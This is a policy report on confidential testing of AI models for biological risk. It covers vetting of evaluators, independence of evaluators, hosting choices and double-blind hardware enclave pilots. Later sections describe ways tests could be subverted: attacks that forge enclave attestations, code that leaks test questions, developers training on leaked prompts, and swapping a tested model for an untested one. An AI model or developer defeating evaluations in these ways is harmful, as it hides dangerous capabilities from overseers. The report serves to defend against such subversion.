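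### Special Sworn Status in the United States

The US Census Bureau puts outside researchers under much the same duty of secrecy as its own staff, but it reviews their project first. At least two subject experts review the project, and other staff check policy, disclosure risk and whether the data exist. The review takes up to twelve weeks, according to the Census Bureau's *Restricted-Use Data Application Process*. The project must have a statistical purpose, need restricted data, and benefit the Census Bureau in at least one of thirteen listed ways. The Bureau forbids commercial, regulatory and enforcement uses. A host that copied this rule for AI testing would have to turn away an evaluator working for a regulator.

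After the Bureau approves the project, the researcher applies for Special Sworn Status. She submits fingerprints and a notarised document and completes online training. She then fills in a background check form covering where she has lived, worked, studied and travelled, and attends an interview. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which vets people for the US government, does the final review. Applicants must have lived in the United States for 36 of the past 60 months and have the backing of an American institution. Foreign nationals can apply but wait longer. Anyone who works abroad for three months or more after receiving the status loses it until they return and reapply.

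The Bureau tells researchers to allow at least three to four months for this stage. It comes after project approval, so the whole process can take half a year. The Congressional Research Service reports that approval of an application takes 12 to 24 weeks, or longer if a state government or another outside body has to agree.

Successful applicants swear an oath that binds them for life, and they repeat the training every year. The statute on census records allows up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $5,000 for wrongful disclosure, but general federal law may allow larger fines. The Census Bureau's *Oath of Non-Disclosure*, for employees, and its affidavit for people with Special Sworn Status both put the maximum fine at $250,000.

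An evaluator who started either process when a new model became available for testing would still be waiting when the developer released it. But people can be checked earlier, since accreditation lasts for years. AI hosts could keep a standing list of vetted evaluators. They could also approve a type of test in advance, such as a fixed question set that an evaluator runs on every new model, and reserve the slower review for unusual requests like fine-tuning.

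### Checks on people who handle pathogens

The US government's security risk assessment is a closer precedent for hazardous biology than researcher accreditation. It screens people who work with select agents, the pathogens and toxins the government considers most dangerous. The government created it to keep these materials away from people who might intend to misuse them, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Risk Assessments*.

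A laboratory names the people who need access. Each person submits a form and fingerprints, and FBI analysts look for reasons to exclude them. The FBI's *Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group (BRAG) Security Risk Assessment (SRA) Overview* (2024) lists criminal, immigration, terrorism and military databases among its sources, along with some mental health records. The FBI sends the result to the Federal Select Agent Program, which decides whether to grant access.

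Some grounds for exclusion, such as membership of a terrorist organisation, have an obvious link to biological attacks, but others are much broader. The Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* lists unlawful drug use, a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces, and any conviction for a crime that carries more than a year in prison. Nationals of certain countries can't get access unless they are permanent residents of the United States. Approval lasts up to three years, and the FBI receives automatic notice if an approved person is arrested. People who move to another laboratory can take their approval with them. Portable approval would be useful in AI testing too, because a small number of specialists work with several developers.

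By July 2024 the FBI had completed 88,536 assessments and found 500 people barred by law, fewer than six in every thousand. The Federal Select Agent Program reports denying access to 18 people in 2024, when 8,902 approvals were active. These numbers don't show how well the check works, because laboratories tend to put forward people they already employ and trust, and people who expect to fail may never apply. The check would also miss someone who has bad intentions but a clean record.

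An unapproved person may enter a laboratory area where pathogens are kept if an approved escort makes sure that they can't get hold of the agents. An escort can't stop a visitor from remembering hazardous text they read on a screen, so everyone who can see the answers in a biological AI test would need approval, including technicians and the people who review outputs.

### NTI's tiers for biological AI tools

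Existing checks on people don't account for how dangerous a particular model is. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, proposes four risk levels for these tools, with stricter checks at higher levels. Checks are lighter for someone who uses a tool through a programming interface than for someone who downloads the whole model, because the interface's host can monitor use and cut it off.

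| Risk level of the tool | Who may download the full model | Who may use it through an interface |
|---|---|---|
| 1: very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2: low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3: medium | Legitimate users who have a reason to want it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4: high | Legitimate users whose specific project requires it | Legitimate users who have a reason to want it |

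At level 2, the host checks an email address or phone number and confirms that the user belongs to a relevant institution or group. At level 3, it also verifies the user's identity, for example with official identification or a video call, and looks for publications or other signs that they work in science. A user who wants to download a level 4 model has to show project documents, such as evidence of a grant, and the host may contact a colleague who knows about the work. DNA synthesis companies often ask for more than this from customers who order dangerous sequences, and may want a signature from the institution's biosafety officer.

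Carter and Butchello also warn that tests of legitimacy tend to favour people at rich, established institutions. Some of the experts they interviewed wanted flexible criteria, and one wanted a person rather than an automated check to decide. The same bias could affect AI testing. A small non-profit may have a better test than a famous university but fewer documents to prove its standing.

The framework is meant for people who want to use a tool, so it doesn't suit evaluators well. A tool's risk level depends on what it can do, so someone has to test it before anyone knows which checks its users should pass. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that there is no established method for assigning the levels. It would be sensible to treat an untested model as high-risk until the results are in, at least if its developers trained it on data about dangerous pathogens. The evaluator would then have to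 describe a specific project to whoever controls the model, and if that is the developer, the description could reveal what the test covers.

### What a check can establish

The table compares how the four systems deal with four things a host might want to know about an evaluator.

| System | Identity | Competence | Purpose | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK accreditation | Work email and confirmed qualifications | Degree or experience, plus a test on data handling | Review of the project's ethics and public benefit | No check |
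| Special Sworn Status | Fingerprints, background investigation, interview | Review of whether the team can do the project | Statistical use that benefits the Census Bureau | No check |
| Select Agent assessment | Fingerprints and government records | No check by the FBI | Laboratory states a need; FBI looks for crimes and suspicious ties | No check |
| NTI, level 4 download | Official identification or a call | Links to the scientific community | Project documents | No check |

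An evaluator's identity is the easiest thing to establish. The competence requirement is harder to adapt, because the British course teaches people to protect data, and an evaluator could pass it without knowing how to draw out a model's full ability. That is a safety problem, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look harmless even when the enclave works perfectly.

Purpose is the hardest to check. A reviewer can confirm that a project exists and makes sense, but can't know what someone will do with the knowledge two years later. Lifelong oaths and prison sentences partly make up for this by giving people a reason to keep their word. Contracts are a weaker deterrent, especially for someone willing to help with a biological attack.

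None of the four systems checks whether the researcher is independent of the data holder. They have had less need to, since a statistics office usually loses little if an economist finds that apprentices earn less than graduates. The Census Bureau even requires that projects benefit it. An AI developer with the same rule could turn away any evaluator whose findings might delay a release.

### Four possible hosts

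The host runs the computers and usually decides who gets an account, so it has great influence over the test. The host could be the developer, the evaluator, a government body or a neutral third party. The table shows how refusal, payment and liability would probably work for each. The liability column is the least certain, because it depends mainly on private contracts and national law.

| Host | Who can refuse access | Who pays | Who is probably liable for a leak |
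|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The developer | The developer for computing; the evaluator for its staff, unless the developer funds them | The evaluator for what its staff disclose; the developer for any promise to protect the questions |
| Evaluator | The developer, by withholding the model | The evaluator, from grants or fees | The evaluator, including for stolen weights |
| Government body | The government; also the developer, unless a law compels it to take part | Taxpayers, possibly with fees | The government or individual staff, depending on national law |
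| Neutral third party | The host, and either side by withholding its material | Grants, or fees from one or both sides | The host for failures of the enclave; each side for its own staff |

**Developer.** Most tests of closed models already run on the developer's systems, which avoids moving the weights. This arrangement also gives the developer the most control, since the developer can read ordinary queries, limit the evaluator's time and decide which accounts to open. An outside panel could take over decisions about who is admitted without any hardware being moved.

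Having the evaluator run the enclave suits open biological design models, whose weights are already public. The developer of a closed model seems unlikely to agree to this. A non-profit evaluator that lost the weights of a leading model could never pay for the damage, so a contract making the evaluator liable would give the developer little protection.

Unlike private hosts, government bodies can run background checks and, where the law allows, prosecute people who leak. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart already test unreleased models. But a government may want to keep a worrying result to itself, and a developer may not want to send its most valuable asset to another country's security services. Public hosting also isn't always free to users. Under the Digital Economy Act, public authorities may charge researchers for preparing data, but no more than the work costs.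 The universities and other institutions that host the Census Bureau's research centres charge for access, and linking a researcher's own records about people to the Bureau's data costs at least $25,000 per dataset.

A neutral host is attractive in principle because it has no stake in the score. Both sides still have to trust its staff, unless a hardware enclave prevents the staff from reading the material. The host also needs income, and if developers pay all of its fees and can take their business elsewhere, it will have a reason to please them.

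In Britain, the UK Statistics Authority accredits enclaves run by various organisations, checks their security and can withdraw its approval. A similar authority for AI testing could accept a developer's servers as the place to run a closed model while itself deciding who may examine it. The developer could still withhold the model, just as British data owners can refuse to share their records. But a refusal would at least be visible, because the authority would know which qualified evaluator had asked.

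### Enclaves for hazardous training data

The data used to train some biological models may limit the choice of host. Bloomfield and colleagues propose five Biosecurity Data Levels for data about pathogens. Level 0 contains the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. Level 1 covers data from which a model could learn general patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Levels 2 and 3 cover data on how particular groups of viruses behave in animals and in people. Level 4 covers data on variants more dangerous than the known natural forms. The controls would apply to newly created data, and governments would lift them for a pathogen causing a major outbreak.

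Researchers would use the most hazardous data inside trusted research environments, under continuous monitoring. They could train models there but not export the raw weights of any model trained on high-hazard data. Keeping the data inside would also make data filtering more durable, because it would be harder for outsiders to get the data needed to restore a filtered model's abilities.

The proposal concerns training data and does not set out a way to run capability tests, but it would still affect them. If the weights can't leave the enclave, evaluators have to test the model there, and the organisation that runs the enclave has to host them whether or not it is suited to the job. It would then need people who understand model evaluation as well as people who can guard a dataset.

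The levels are based on the assumption that a model gains dangerous abilities mainly from data closely related to them, which Bloomfield and colleagues say needs more testing. Some models already predict how well viruses will spread or survive from genetic sequences alone. If general biological models can learn dangerous abilities from large amounts of ordinary data, strict controls on levels 3 and 4 will protect less than expected, and tests of the finished models will matter more.

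### When the developer chooses its examiner

In most outside tests, the developer decides whom to invite. It can favour an organisation whose tests its models tend to pass, or stop inviting one that has published an unfavourable report. Developers have good reasons to be selective, since outsiders get access to an unreleased product and few organisations have the necessary skills. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, says outside assessments may help to confirm safety claims "in appropriate contexts". As long as developers judge which contexts are appropriate, testing organisations depend on their goodwill for future work.

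Evaluators have responded with their own standard for independent evaluations, AEF-1. Transluce, a non-profit research lab in San Francisco, announced the standard in its invitation *AI Evaluator Forum*, along with the launch of the forum itself, a network of independent testing organisations. SecureBio helped to write AEF-1 and follows it in every assessment. Under the standard, evaluators should obtain enough access, avoid conflicts of interest, keep control of the analysis, describe their methods openly and protect sensitive information.

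SecureBio has published how it applies these rules. It sometimes asks companies to cover the cost of a test, but it refuses payment that depends on the result and discloses in every public report whether it received funding. No AI developer may have financial or organisational control over its work. SecureBio chooses its own methods and asks for versions of the model without safety filters or safety training. If its access was too limited to judge something important, it says so in the report. Developers see the report early to identify confidential business information, but they have no right to remove unfavourable results.

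Other rules protect the test from the company whose model is being tested. SecureBio bars companies from training on its evaluations and does not give them the answers to its private tasks. It reports overall scores so that developers can't work out which tasks to improve on. It also keeps a separate set of tasks that it shares with nobody, and compares a model's scores on the two sets for signs that the other tasks have leaked. But using the held-back tasks still means sending them to the developer's servers, unless the model runs somewhere its developer can't read the input.

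These principles reduce the developer's influence over a test that is already under way, but they can't make a developer commission one. SecureBio reserves the right to turn down work when the protections against harmful use are too weak, but it has no right to examine a model whose developer prefers another evaluator. The standard is also voluntary, and the evaluators who wrote it judge their own compliance. Disclosing a payment lets readers judge a possible bias but doesn't remove it.

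Brundage and colleagues suggest further-reaching remedies. They want standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditing firms. They also call for new ways to pay auditors, because an auditor who relies on the audited company for income has a reason to go easy on it. An independent body would accredit auditors and could revoke accreditation for poor work, much as an American oversight board supervises the firms that audit public companies.

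Accreditation alone would still let a developer choose the most lenient accredited evaluator. The accrediting body could prevent this by assigning the next qualified organisation in turn to each new model and letting the developer object only for a stated reason, such as a security concern or a link to a competitor. This would work badly while only a handful of organisations can test for biological risks, since they would repeatedly evaluate the same few developers. It would also need a law or a binding agreement, because a developer could otherwise decline the assignment.

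Brundage and colleagues also propose legal protection, known as a safe harbour, for auditors and safety researchers who act in good faith and follow good practice. In biology, this protection should cover an evaluator who produces hazardous text during an agreed test, but not one who carelessly lets the text leak.

### The legal position in late 2026

Most outside testing still depends on voluntary agreements with developers. Governments have begun to build on these agreements, but more slowly for testing than for auditing in general.

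In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST, signed a research agreement with OpenMined in March 2026. NIST's *Announcement* (2026) says the two will use OpenMined's software to study ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping the model, the data or the benchmark confidential. The results will inform voluntary standards. The agreement could help settle how confidential evaluations should work, but it does not require any developer to undergo one.

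The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, is also voluntary. It covers AI in general, which the administration calls "super intelligence". According to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. The companies hire the auditors themselves, so the accord does little to solve the problem of companies choosing who evaluates them.

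The European Union has gone further by placing binding duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models through its AI Act. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The code expects them to give outside evaluators appropriate access, but gives little detail on what that means. Applying it also requires deciding who counts as a suitable evaluator. In June, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) asked experts to help define the independence and qualifications that evaluator organisations should have, and announced a workshop planned for July. Such requirements could fill the empty column in the comparison of vetting systems if they cover who selects and pays the evaluator as well as who owns it.

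Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law in the US to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. An audit does not necessarily include a capability test, however, because an auditor can check whether a company followed its safety procedures without asking the model any questions about biology.

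## Running a test that neither side can read

Vetting and contracts limit who can read a secret, but someone still can. A double-blind evaluation is designed so that the evaluator never sees the model's weights and the developer never sees the questions or answers. Both sides load their material into a hardware enclave, which releases only the results they have agreed on.

Chip makers designed hardware enclaves for a simpler case, in which a customer rents a computer from an owner they don't trust. In their 2026 technical report, Trask and colleagues point out that the owner could cheat by reading the customer's data, or by running a different program and sending back false results. An enclave guards against both, but only for one customer. A double-blind evaluation has two customers who don't fully trust each other either, so it needs software inside the enclave that holds each side's material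 and runs nothing until both agree. OpenMined makes an open-source program for this called PySyft.

In a classic example, two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. One of them starts an enclave running a short public program that accepts two numbers, reports which is larger, deletes both and shuts down. Each millionaire checks that the enclave is running that program and then sends in a balance. An AI test replaces the numbers with a model and a set of questions. Much of the difficulty comes from also replacing the short program with a large body of code, parts of which the owners want to keep secret.

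### From mock assets to shutdown

Suppose a non-profit has 280 unpublished virology questions and wants to use them to test a developer's new model. Each side first makes a mock version of its asset, with the same format as the real one but invented contents. The non-profit might supply five made-up questions, and the developer a dummy model that returns text in the right format. The evaluator writes and debugs the test code on these mocks, much as OpenSAFELY's researchers develop their code on dummy data.

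OpenMined had already used mock data in a 2023 trial with the video platform Dailymotion. Outside researchers wrote code to test whether the site's algorithm favoured suggestive videos, and Dailymotion ran the code on the real records. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, the researchers found that the algorithm did not favour such videos, and they never saw the real records.

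Next, the evaluator submits the code along with rules about what it may use, how it may run and who receives the output. Before anything runs, the developer's staff check the test code for anything that could leak the weights, and the evaluator's staff check the developer's inference code for anything that could leak the questions. Both sides must approve, so a developer can still block a test it doesn't like, however good the technology is.

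Developers may not want outsiders to read all their inference code, and evaluators may want to hide their scoring methods. Trask and colleagues' procedure lets either side black out parts of its code. A program then checks that the hidden parts use only functions on an approved list. These functions, such as adding two arrays of numbers, cannot send data anywhere. This is possible because inference code can be broken down into simple open-source operations, and the secret is how the developer combines them.

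Before sending anything secret, each side requests an attestation from the enclave, the signed statement of the software it is running, and compares it with the software they expect. The weights and the questions then travel over encrypted connections that end inside the enclave. In the 2026 version of the procedure, both sides upload their material before they approve the code, but the enclave runs nothing until both have approved. The side that rented the machine can switch it off but has no other special powers over it.

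The enclave then runs the test and sends the results to whoever the two sides have named, which may be one or both of them. Output checking determines how much detail the results should contain. Finally, the enclave shuts down and the chip destroys its temporary key, so nobody can read anything left in memory.

Staff at a census enclave check a table after the researcher produces it. In a double-blind evaluation, the two sides check the code before it runs, and nobody has to review the output. If they miss an error in the code, there may be no later check to catch it.

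### What attestation proves

An attestation is essentially a signed list of fingerprints. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file, and changing anything in the file changes the fingerprint. When the machine starts, each layer of software fingerprints the next before handing over control, from the firmware through the operating system to the application. The chip signs the list with a private key derived from secrets that its manufacturer burned into it.

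A valid signature shows that the statement came from a genuine chip, because the manufacturer publishes certificates for its chips' keys. The fingerprints show what software the machine loaded. The person checking also sends the enclave a random number, which the chip includes in the statement to show that the statement is new. The statement contains a public key that the enclave created when it started. That key ties the encrypted connection to the same enclave, so the questions can't end up on a different machine.

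A fingerprint is useful only to someone who knows which software it belongs to. The design therefore calls for software that anyone can rebuild, bit for bit, from public source code. Evaluators can rebuild it themselves or rely on someone they trust to do so. If the operator has substituted other software, one honest person can expose the substitution by rebuilding the original and publishing the mismatch.

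Attestation shows which software the machine loaded, but not whether that software is safe. The chip would sign the fingerprint of a program that sends every question to the developer. The fingerprints also describe the software only as it was when loaded, so the operating system inside the enclave has to have features like remote login switched off. Otherwise, an administrator could log in and change the code after both sides had checked it. A valid attestation also does not show that the answers are correct or that the questions are any good.

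Only the chip company can rebuild the processor's microcode and security firmware, the lowest layers, because their source code is secret. Trask and colleagues accept this because anyone who relies on the manufacturer's signature already trusts the manufacturer. They add that every customer gets the same firmware, so a machine's operator would find it hard to use the firmware against one victim, and that an evaluator can reject a chip whose firmware is too old.

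Most evaluators would struggle to check even the public layers. NCC Group (2025), a security consultancy, reviewed Google's Private AI Compute, a separate system that uses similar technology. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the review, which excluded the confidential computing platform built on AMD's enclave technology. By comparison, SecureBio had 18 days with GPT-6.2 Astra. An evaluator with that little time would have to rely on a software package that others had already examined and that both sides used unchanged.

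### The 2024 pilot

In the 2024 trial, Anthropic and the UK institute each ran a small group of servers and connected it to an enclave on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The enclave combined an AMD processor with an Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI. Microsoft's and Nvidia's own services checked the attestations.

The test used GPT-2 and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of real secrets. Anthropic could read the institute's test code, and the researcher running the test could see the model's full design. Showing the researcher the design was harmless with GPT-2, but most developers would not accept it with a new model.

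In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues timed the process with everyone on the same call. Writing and approving the computation and getting the results back took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the assets into the enclave, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent the rest, about 96% of the total, reaching agreement.

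*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, published in 2025, reports that the run took under two hours once the model and the dataset were in the enclave, and cites the OpenMined write-up as its source for the trial. This is consistent with the 71 seconds in the write-up, but a reader could take it to mean a run of an hour or more. The two hours may be a cautious upper limit, or may include some of the setup. Neither text explains the difference, but the first-hand timings are better to use because they are more precise.

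Neither figure is a good guide to how long a real test would take. Five rows of data are far fewer than the hundreds of questions in a typical biological test, and approving code for a public model is much easier than approving code that has access to a company's most valuable secret. The 28 minutes also exclude the time each organisation needed to get permission to take part. OpenMined's team had said they wanted to measure this, but they published no figure for it.

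The pilot was still useful because it showed which parts of the process take effort. Participants found that the process exposed them to a lot of technical detail, and they wanted something as simple as the padlock a web browser shows for a secure connection.

### The Gemini pilots of 2026

Two years later, both sides put real secrets into an enclave, apparently for the first time. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the tests on Google DeepMind's behalf on 27 August. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whose weights Google has not published. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, tested it first, followed by the Singapore AI Safety Institute, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

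The evaluators wanted to keep Google from training on their prompts, whether by accident or on purpose, and Google wanted to protect its weights and inference code. Both relied on the usual assumptions about hardware enclaves, most importantly that the cloud company and the chip manufacturer would not collude.

The test ran on one Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor that encrypts its memory and a single Nvidia H100 with its own 80 gigabytes of memory. Google streamed the weights into the enclave and ran the model there with its own serving software.

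AVERI used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, the first version has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones in each language. The pilot used a selection from a reserve set that no model had processed. Singapore's institute brought its own private prompts, written to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

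Some of AVERI's prompts concerned biological hazards, and others covered chemical, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. But AILuminate grades whether a model's responses are safe, so it is closer to a refusal test than to the Virology Capabilities Test. Trask and colleagues don't say how many prompts were about biology, or whether any answer contained dangerous detail. The pilots didn't include the hardest case, in which an evaluator puts expert questions about dangerous biology to a leading model with its safeguards off.

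AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the outputs, so the test was hidden from Google but not from AVERI. In a biological capability test, the same arrangement would leave the evaluator holding any hazardous text the model produced. Having software grade the answers inside the enclave would avoid this, but it raises the separate problem of whether scores can be valid when nobody reads the answers.

The technical report doesn't give scores, the number of prompts, the cost or how long the work took. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5%, but they take this figure from a 2023 Nvidia post and did not measure it in the pilot. The slowdown in the GLM-5.1 trial was much larger, but most of it came from the inspection software. Trask and colleagues say the main obstacle is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code review.

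The table compares the two rounds of trials.

| | 2024 pilot | 2026 pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, public | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, weights secret |
| Test material | Five rows of a public biology dataset | Unreleased prompts from MLCommons and Singapore's institute |
| Organisation supplying the model | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
| Cloud company | Microsoft | Google |
| Chips | AMD processor, Nvidia H100 | Intel processor, Nvidia H100 |
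| Who checked the attestation | Microsoft's and Nvidia's services | Google's services, with Nvidia's software for the H100 |
| Published scores | None | None |

Trask and colleagues admit three weaknesses in the 2026 set-up. First, part of Gemini's inference code uses Google's own functions, and replacing them with open-source ones would have been too much work. The evaluators therefore couldn't inspect all the code, and the automatic check couldn't cover it all either. AVERI knew and accepted this. Second, outsiders can read the source code of the enclave's operating system but can't rebuild an identical copy, because each build includes private signing keys. Third, the pilots relied on Google's services to sign and verify the attestation report.

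These weaknesses matter more in combination because the evaluators wanted to hide their prompts from Google, which owned the model, ran the cloud, checked the attestation and wrote the code that nobody outside could inspect. In the 2024 trial, by contrast, the model's supplier and the cloud company were different firms.

The 2026 arrangement protects an evaluator whose main worry is that prompts might slip into training data by accident, because it keeps the prompts out of ordinary logs, where such accidents usually begin. It gives much less assurance to an evaluator who thinks the developer might look on purpose. Isaac and colleagues expect the method to be particularly important for highly sensitive tests, including those by government bodies, but evaluators are also most likely to want protection from deliberate snooping in those tests. Running the enclave on a cloud that the developer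 doesn't own, with someone else checking the attestation, would remove much of the problem, but the developer would then have to send its weights to another company's machines.

### Medical models on patients' scans

MedPerf takes a similar approach to a similar problem in medical AI. MLCommons launched the open-source platform in 2023 so that developers could test models on data from many hospitals. Each hospital kept its own data, which protected patients, but developers may not want to give their models to every participating hospital.

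Since August 2026, MedPerf has also run in hardware enclaves on Google Cloud, with the same Intel memory encryption and Nvidia H100s as the Gemini pilots. *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that neither the participants nor Google can see the patient data or the model's code during a test. Before releasing any patient data, the system proves that approved code is running on the intended hardware.

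Researchers are using the platform to test models that analyse brain scans for tumours. Tumours such as glioblastoma are so rare that no single hospital has many scans, so testing a model properly takes several institutions, often in different countries. One model was 95% accurate at one institution and 63% accurate at another, so a developer who had tested it only at the first would have badly overestimated its accuracy.

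MedPerf is the closest link between health data enclaves and double-blind AI tests. Its users process real patient records, which fall under strict privacy rules, on the kind of machine an AI evaluator would use. This is better evidence than anything from the 2024 pilot that institutions will trust the hardware with sensitive material.

The tumour-outlining test is weaker evidence for biological capability tests, because seeing a tumour outline doesn't help anyone cause harm. Specialists can also mark the correct outline on each scan in advance, so code can calculate the model's accuracy without anyone reading its output. An open-ended answer to a virology question is harder to grade and more dangerous to release.

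### Attacks on the chips

Hardware enclaves have a history of security flaws. In 2024, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues mentioned several older kinds of attack, including ones that read data left behind inside the processor and ones that deliberately cause it to make errors. They thought fixing the underlying flaws had made enclaves on ordinary processors more mature and better trusted. Nvidia's version for AI chips was still in public testing at the time. Since then, researchers have published cheap attacks that defeat current products.

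In October 2025, researchers from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham published an attack called Battering RAM. They attached a device costing about $50 to a server's memory and got past the protections of both Intel's and AMD's enclaves on machines with an older type of memory. The same month, a team including researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that uses less than $1,000 of equipment and works on servers with the newer memory that current enclaves use.

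TEE.fail is the more serious of the two for AI testing because the researchers extracted the keys that chips use to sign attestations. Someone with a stolen key can make an unprotected machine look like a genuine enclave. An evaluator would check the attestation, find nothing wrong and send the questions to a computer whose owner could read them. The researchers also showed that a stolen key could undermine the protections on Nvidia's AI chips, so the attack affects both technologies that Google used in the Gemini pilots.

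Both attacks require physical access to the server, and TEE.fail also requires control of its system software. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to prevent physical attacks of this kind, and AMD said it did not plan to release a fix. That position is defensible when the customer rents a machine in a well-guarded data centre and worries mainly about hackers.

It is less reassuring in a double-blind test, because the people who can most easily reach the server work for the cloud company. If that company also owns the model, the organisation that shouldn't see the questions controls the building. An attestation identifies a chip but doesn't show where it is or who has been near it. The two sides could put the machine in a data centre that neither controls and have someone inspect it, but they would then rely on guards and locks, as data enclaves do.

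Other attacks need no physical access. In January 2026, researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany disclosed StackWarp, a flaw in several generations of AMD processors. Someone in control of the host machine could use it to interfere with a program running inside AMD's enclave and extract secrets. AMD released updates that fix the flaw. An evaluator can refuse any chip with outdated firmware, but this protects only against flaws that are already public.

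How much these attacks matter depends on which secret is at stake. If the enclave is in the developer's own data centre, using it adds little risk for the developer, whose weights are probably stored nearby anyway, so the evaluator bears most of the remaining risk. An attack takes a few thousand dollars in equipment and staff time, far less than a good score is worth commercially, but a developer caught opening a server to read test questions would face a scandal. The fear of scandal may be enough to protect a commercial benchmark. It is a weaker safeguard for questions that would themselves help someone cause a biological disaster, because the danger then comes from a single employee or intruder rather than from company policy.

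An evaluator and a developer can also choose a host that both trust to see everything. NIST offers this through its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation programme. Developers volunteer their models, and NIST tests them on unseen data in an isolated environment. The first three tasks are about image analysis, not biology. This method depends on NIST's staff and procedures more than on secrets inside a chip, so it suits governments better than small non-profits.

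### Models that span many chips

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ran on a single H100, but the largest models need many chips. At one byte per parameter, GLM-5.1's weights alone would need at least ten chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The chips must exchange data constantly while the model runs, and someone watching the connections can learn from the traffic even if they can't decrypt it.

The timing of these exchanges could reveal proprietary information about the model, as the OpenMined team warned in 2024. For example, it might show how the developer has divided the model between chips. The amount of traffic also depends on the model's inputs and outputs, so it might reveal the length of questions and answers. An observer can usually learn little from an answer's length, but it could be enough to show which questions the model refused.

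Engineers can hide such patterns by adding delays or dummy traffic, but this slows the system. The GLM-5.1 trial used public weights, so nobody had much reason to look for this kind of leak. Trask and colleagues say their next goal is large groups of connected chips.

### Approved code that leaks

Even a perfect enclave lets out whatever the approved code sends out, and that code can leak questions by accident. For example, a program that fails on one question might send the developer an error message quoting it. Mock assets let the evaluator find many such errors before the real questions are in the enclave, but the real questions may contain symbols or images that the mocks did not.

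The questions are also easier to smuggle out than the weights because they are much smaller. Suppose a model's weights take up 40 gigabytes and a test returns a thousand answers of 2,000 characters each. Those answers come to about two megabytes, so an evaluator would need about 20,000 runs to hide all the weights in them. The full text of 280 questions of 500 characters each takes up only 140 kilobytes, which would easily fit into a single output file.

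Limiting the size of the output therefore protects the weights well but does little to protect the questions. To protect the questions, the two sides have to restrict what the developer receives. If the developer gets only the number of correct answers out of 280, it receives one of 281 possible values, which is about eight bits of information, or roughly a single typed character. A list of which questions the model got right carries up to 280 bits, and written explanations have no fixed limit.

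For the same reason, the uninspected code in the Gemini pilots matters. Google's functions, the part the evaluators couldn't check, had to handle every prompt in readable form to run the model. To leak the prompts, hidden code would also have had to get around the enclave's restrictions on outgoing data. There is no sign that anything leaked. But the evaluators had to take this partly on trust, and a leak would be difficult to detect later, since a developer that had seen the questions could just score a little better next time.

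Tests in which the model uses tools make this review harder, because the tools themselves create new ways for data to leave.

### Whether the tested model is the one on sale

In a double-blind test, the evaluator can't see the weights, so it is harder to notice if the developer releases a different version from the one it submitted. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* lists protection against swapping an audited model for an unaudited one among the features OpenMined could add. The accounts of the 2024 and 2026 pilots don't describe any such check.

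Part of the solution is for the enclave to calculate a fingerprint of the weights, as it does for software, and include it in the results. This commits the developer to one exact set of weights and reveals nothing useful about them. It is also stricter than the arbitrary identifier that Bucknall and colleagues suggest, because a developer could attach such an identifier to the wrong model by mistake or on purpose.

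Someone then has to compare the fingerprint with the model that customers are using. If the developer also ran its public service in hardware enclaves, each enclave could attest to the weights it had loaded. But the company would have to change how it serves all its users, which is a lot to ask for a test.

Researchers are working on other methods. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary by the research group FAR.AI, describes a meeting in May of more than 100 researchers and engineers on how outsiders can verify facts about AI systems without full access to them. Topics included enclaves, recomputation and zero-knowledge proofs. With recomputation, an auditor could sample answers from the public service, run the same questions through the tested model and check whether the answers match. The match is rarely exact, because models choose their words partly at random and small differences between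 chips can change the result. A zero-knowledge proof would let the developer prove mathematically that an answer came from the fingerprinted weights without revealing them, but producing one for a large model takes a lot of computation.

None of these methods can distinguish an honest change from a dishonest one. Developers often keep adjusting a model until shortly before release. OpenAI replaced a variant of GPT-6.2 Astra during SecureBio's test because the testers had found a fault in it, as outside tests are meant to do. Developers also compress weights to make models cheaper to run. Each of these changes produces a completely new fingerprint, whether or not it affects what the model can do in biology.

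For a capability test with safeguards off, matching the weights is probably enough, since the aim is to find out the worst the model could do. A refusal test measures the whole product, so the filters and instructions would have to match too. For either test, the developer could publish the fingerprint of each version it releases and explain what it has changed since the test, so the evaluator can decide whether to rerun the questions.

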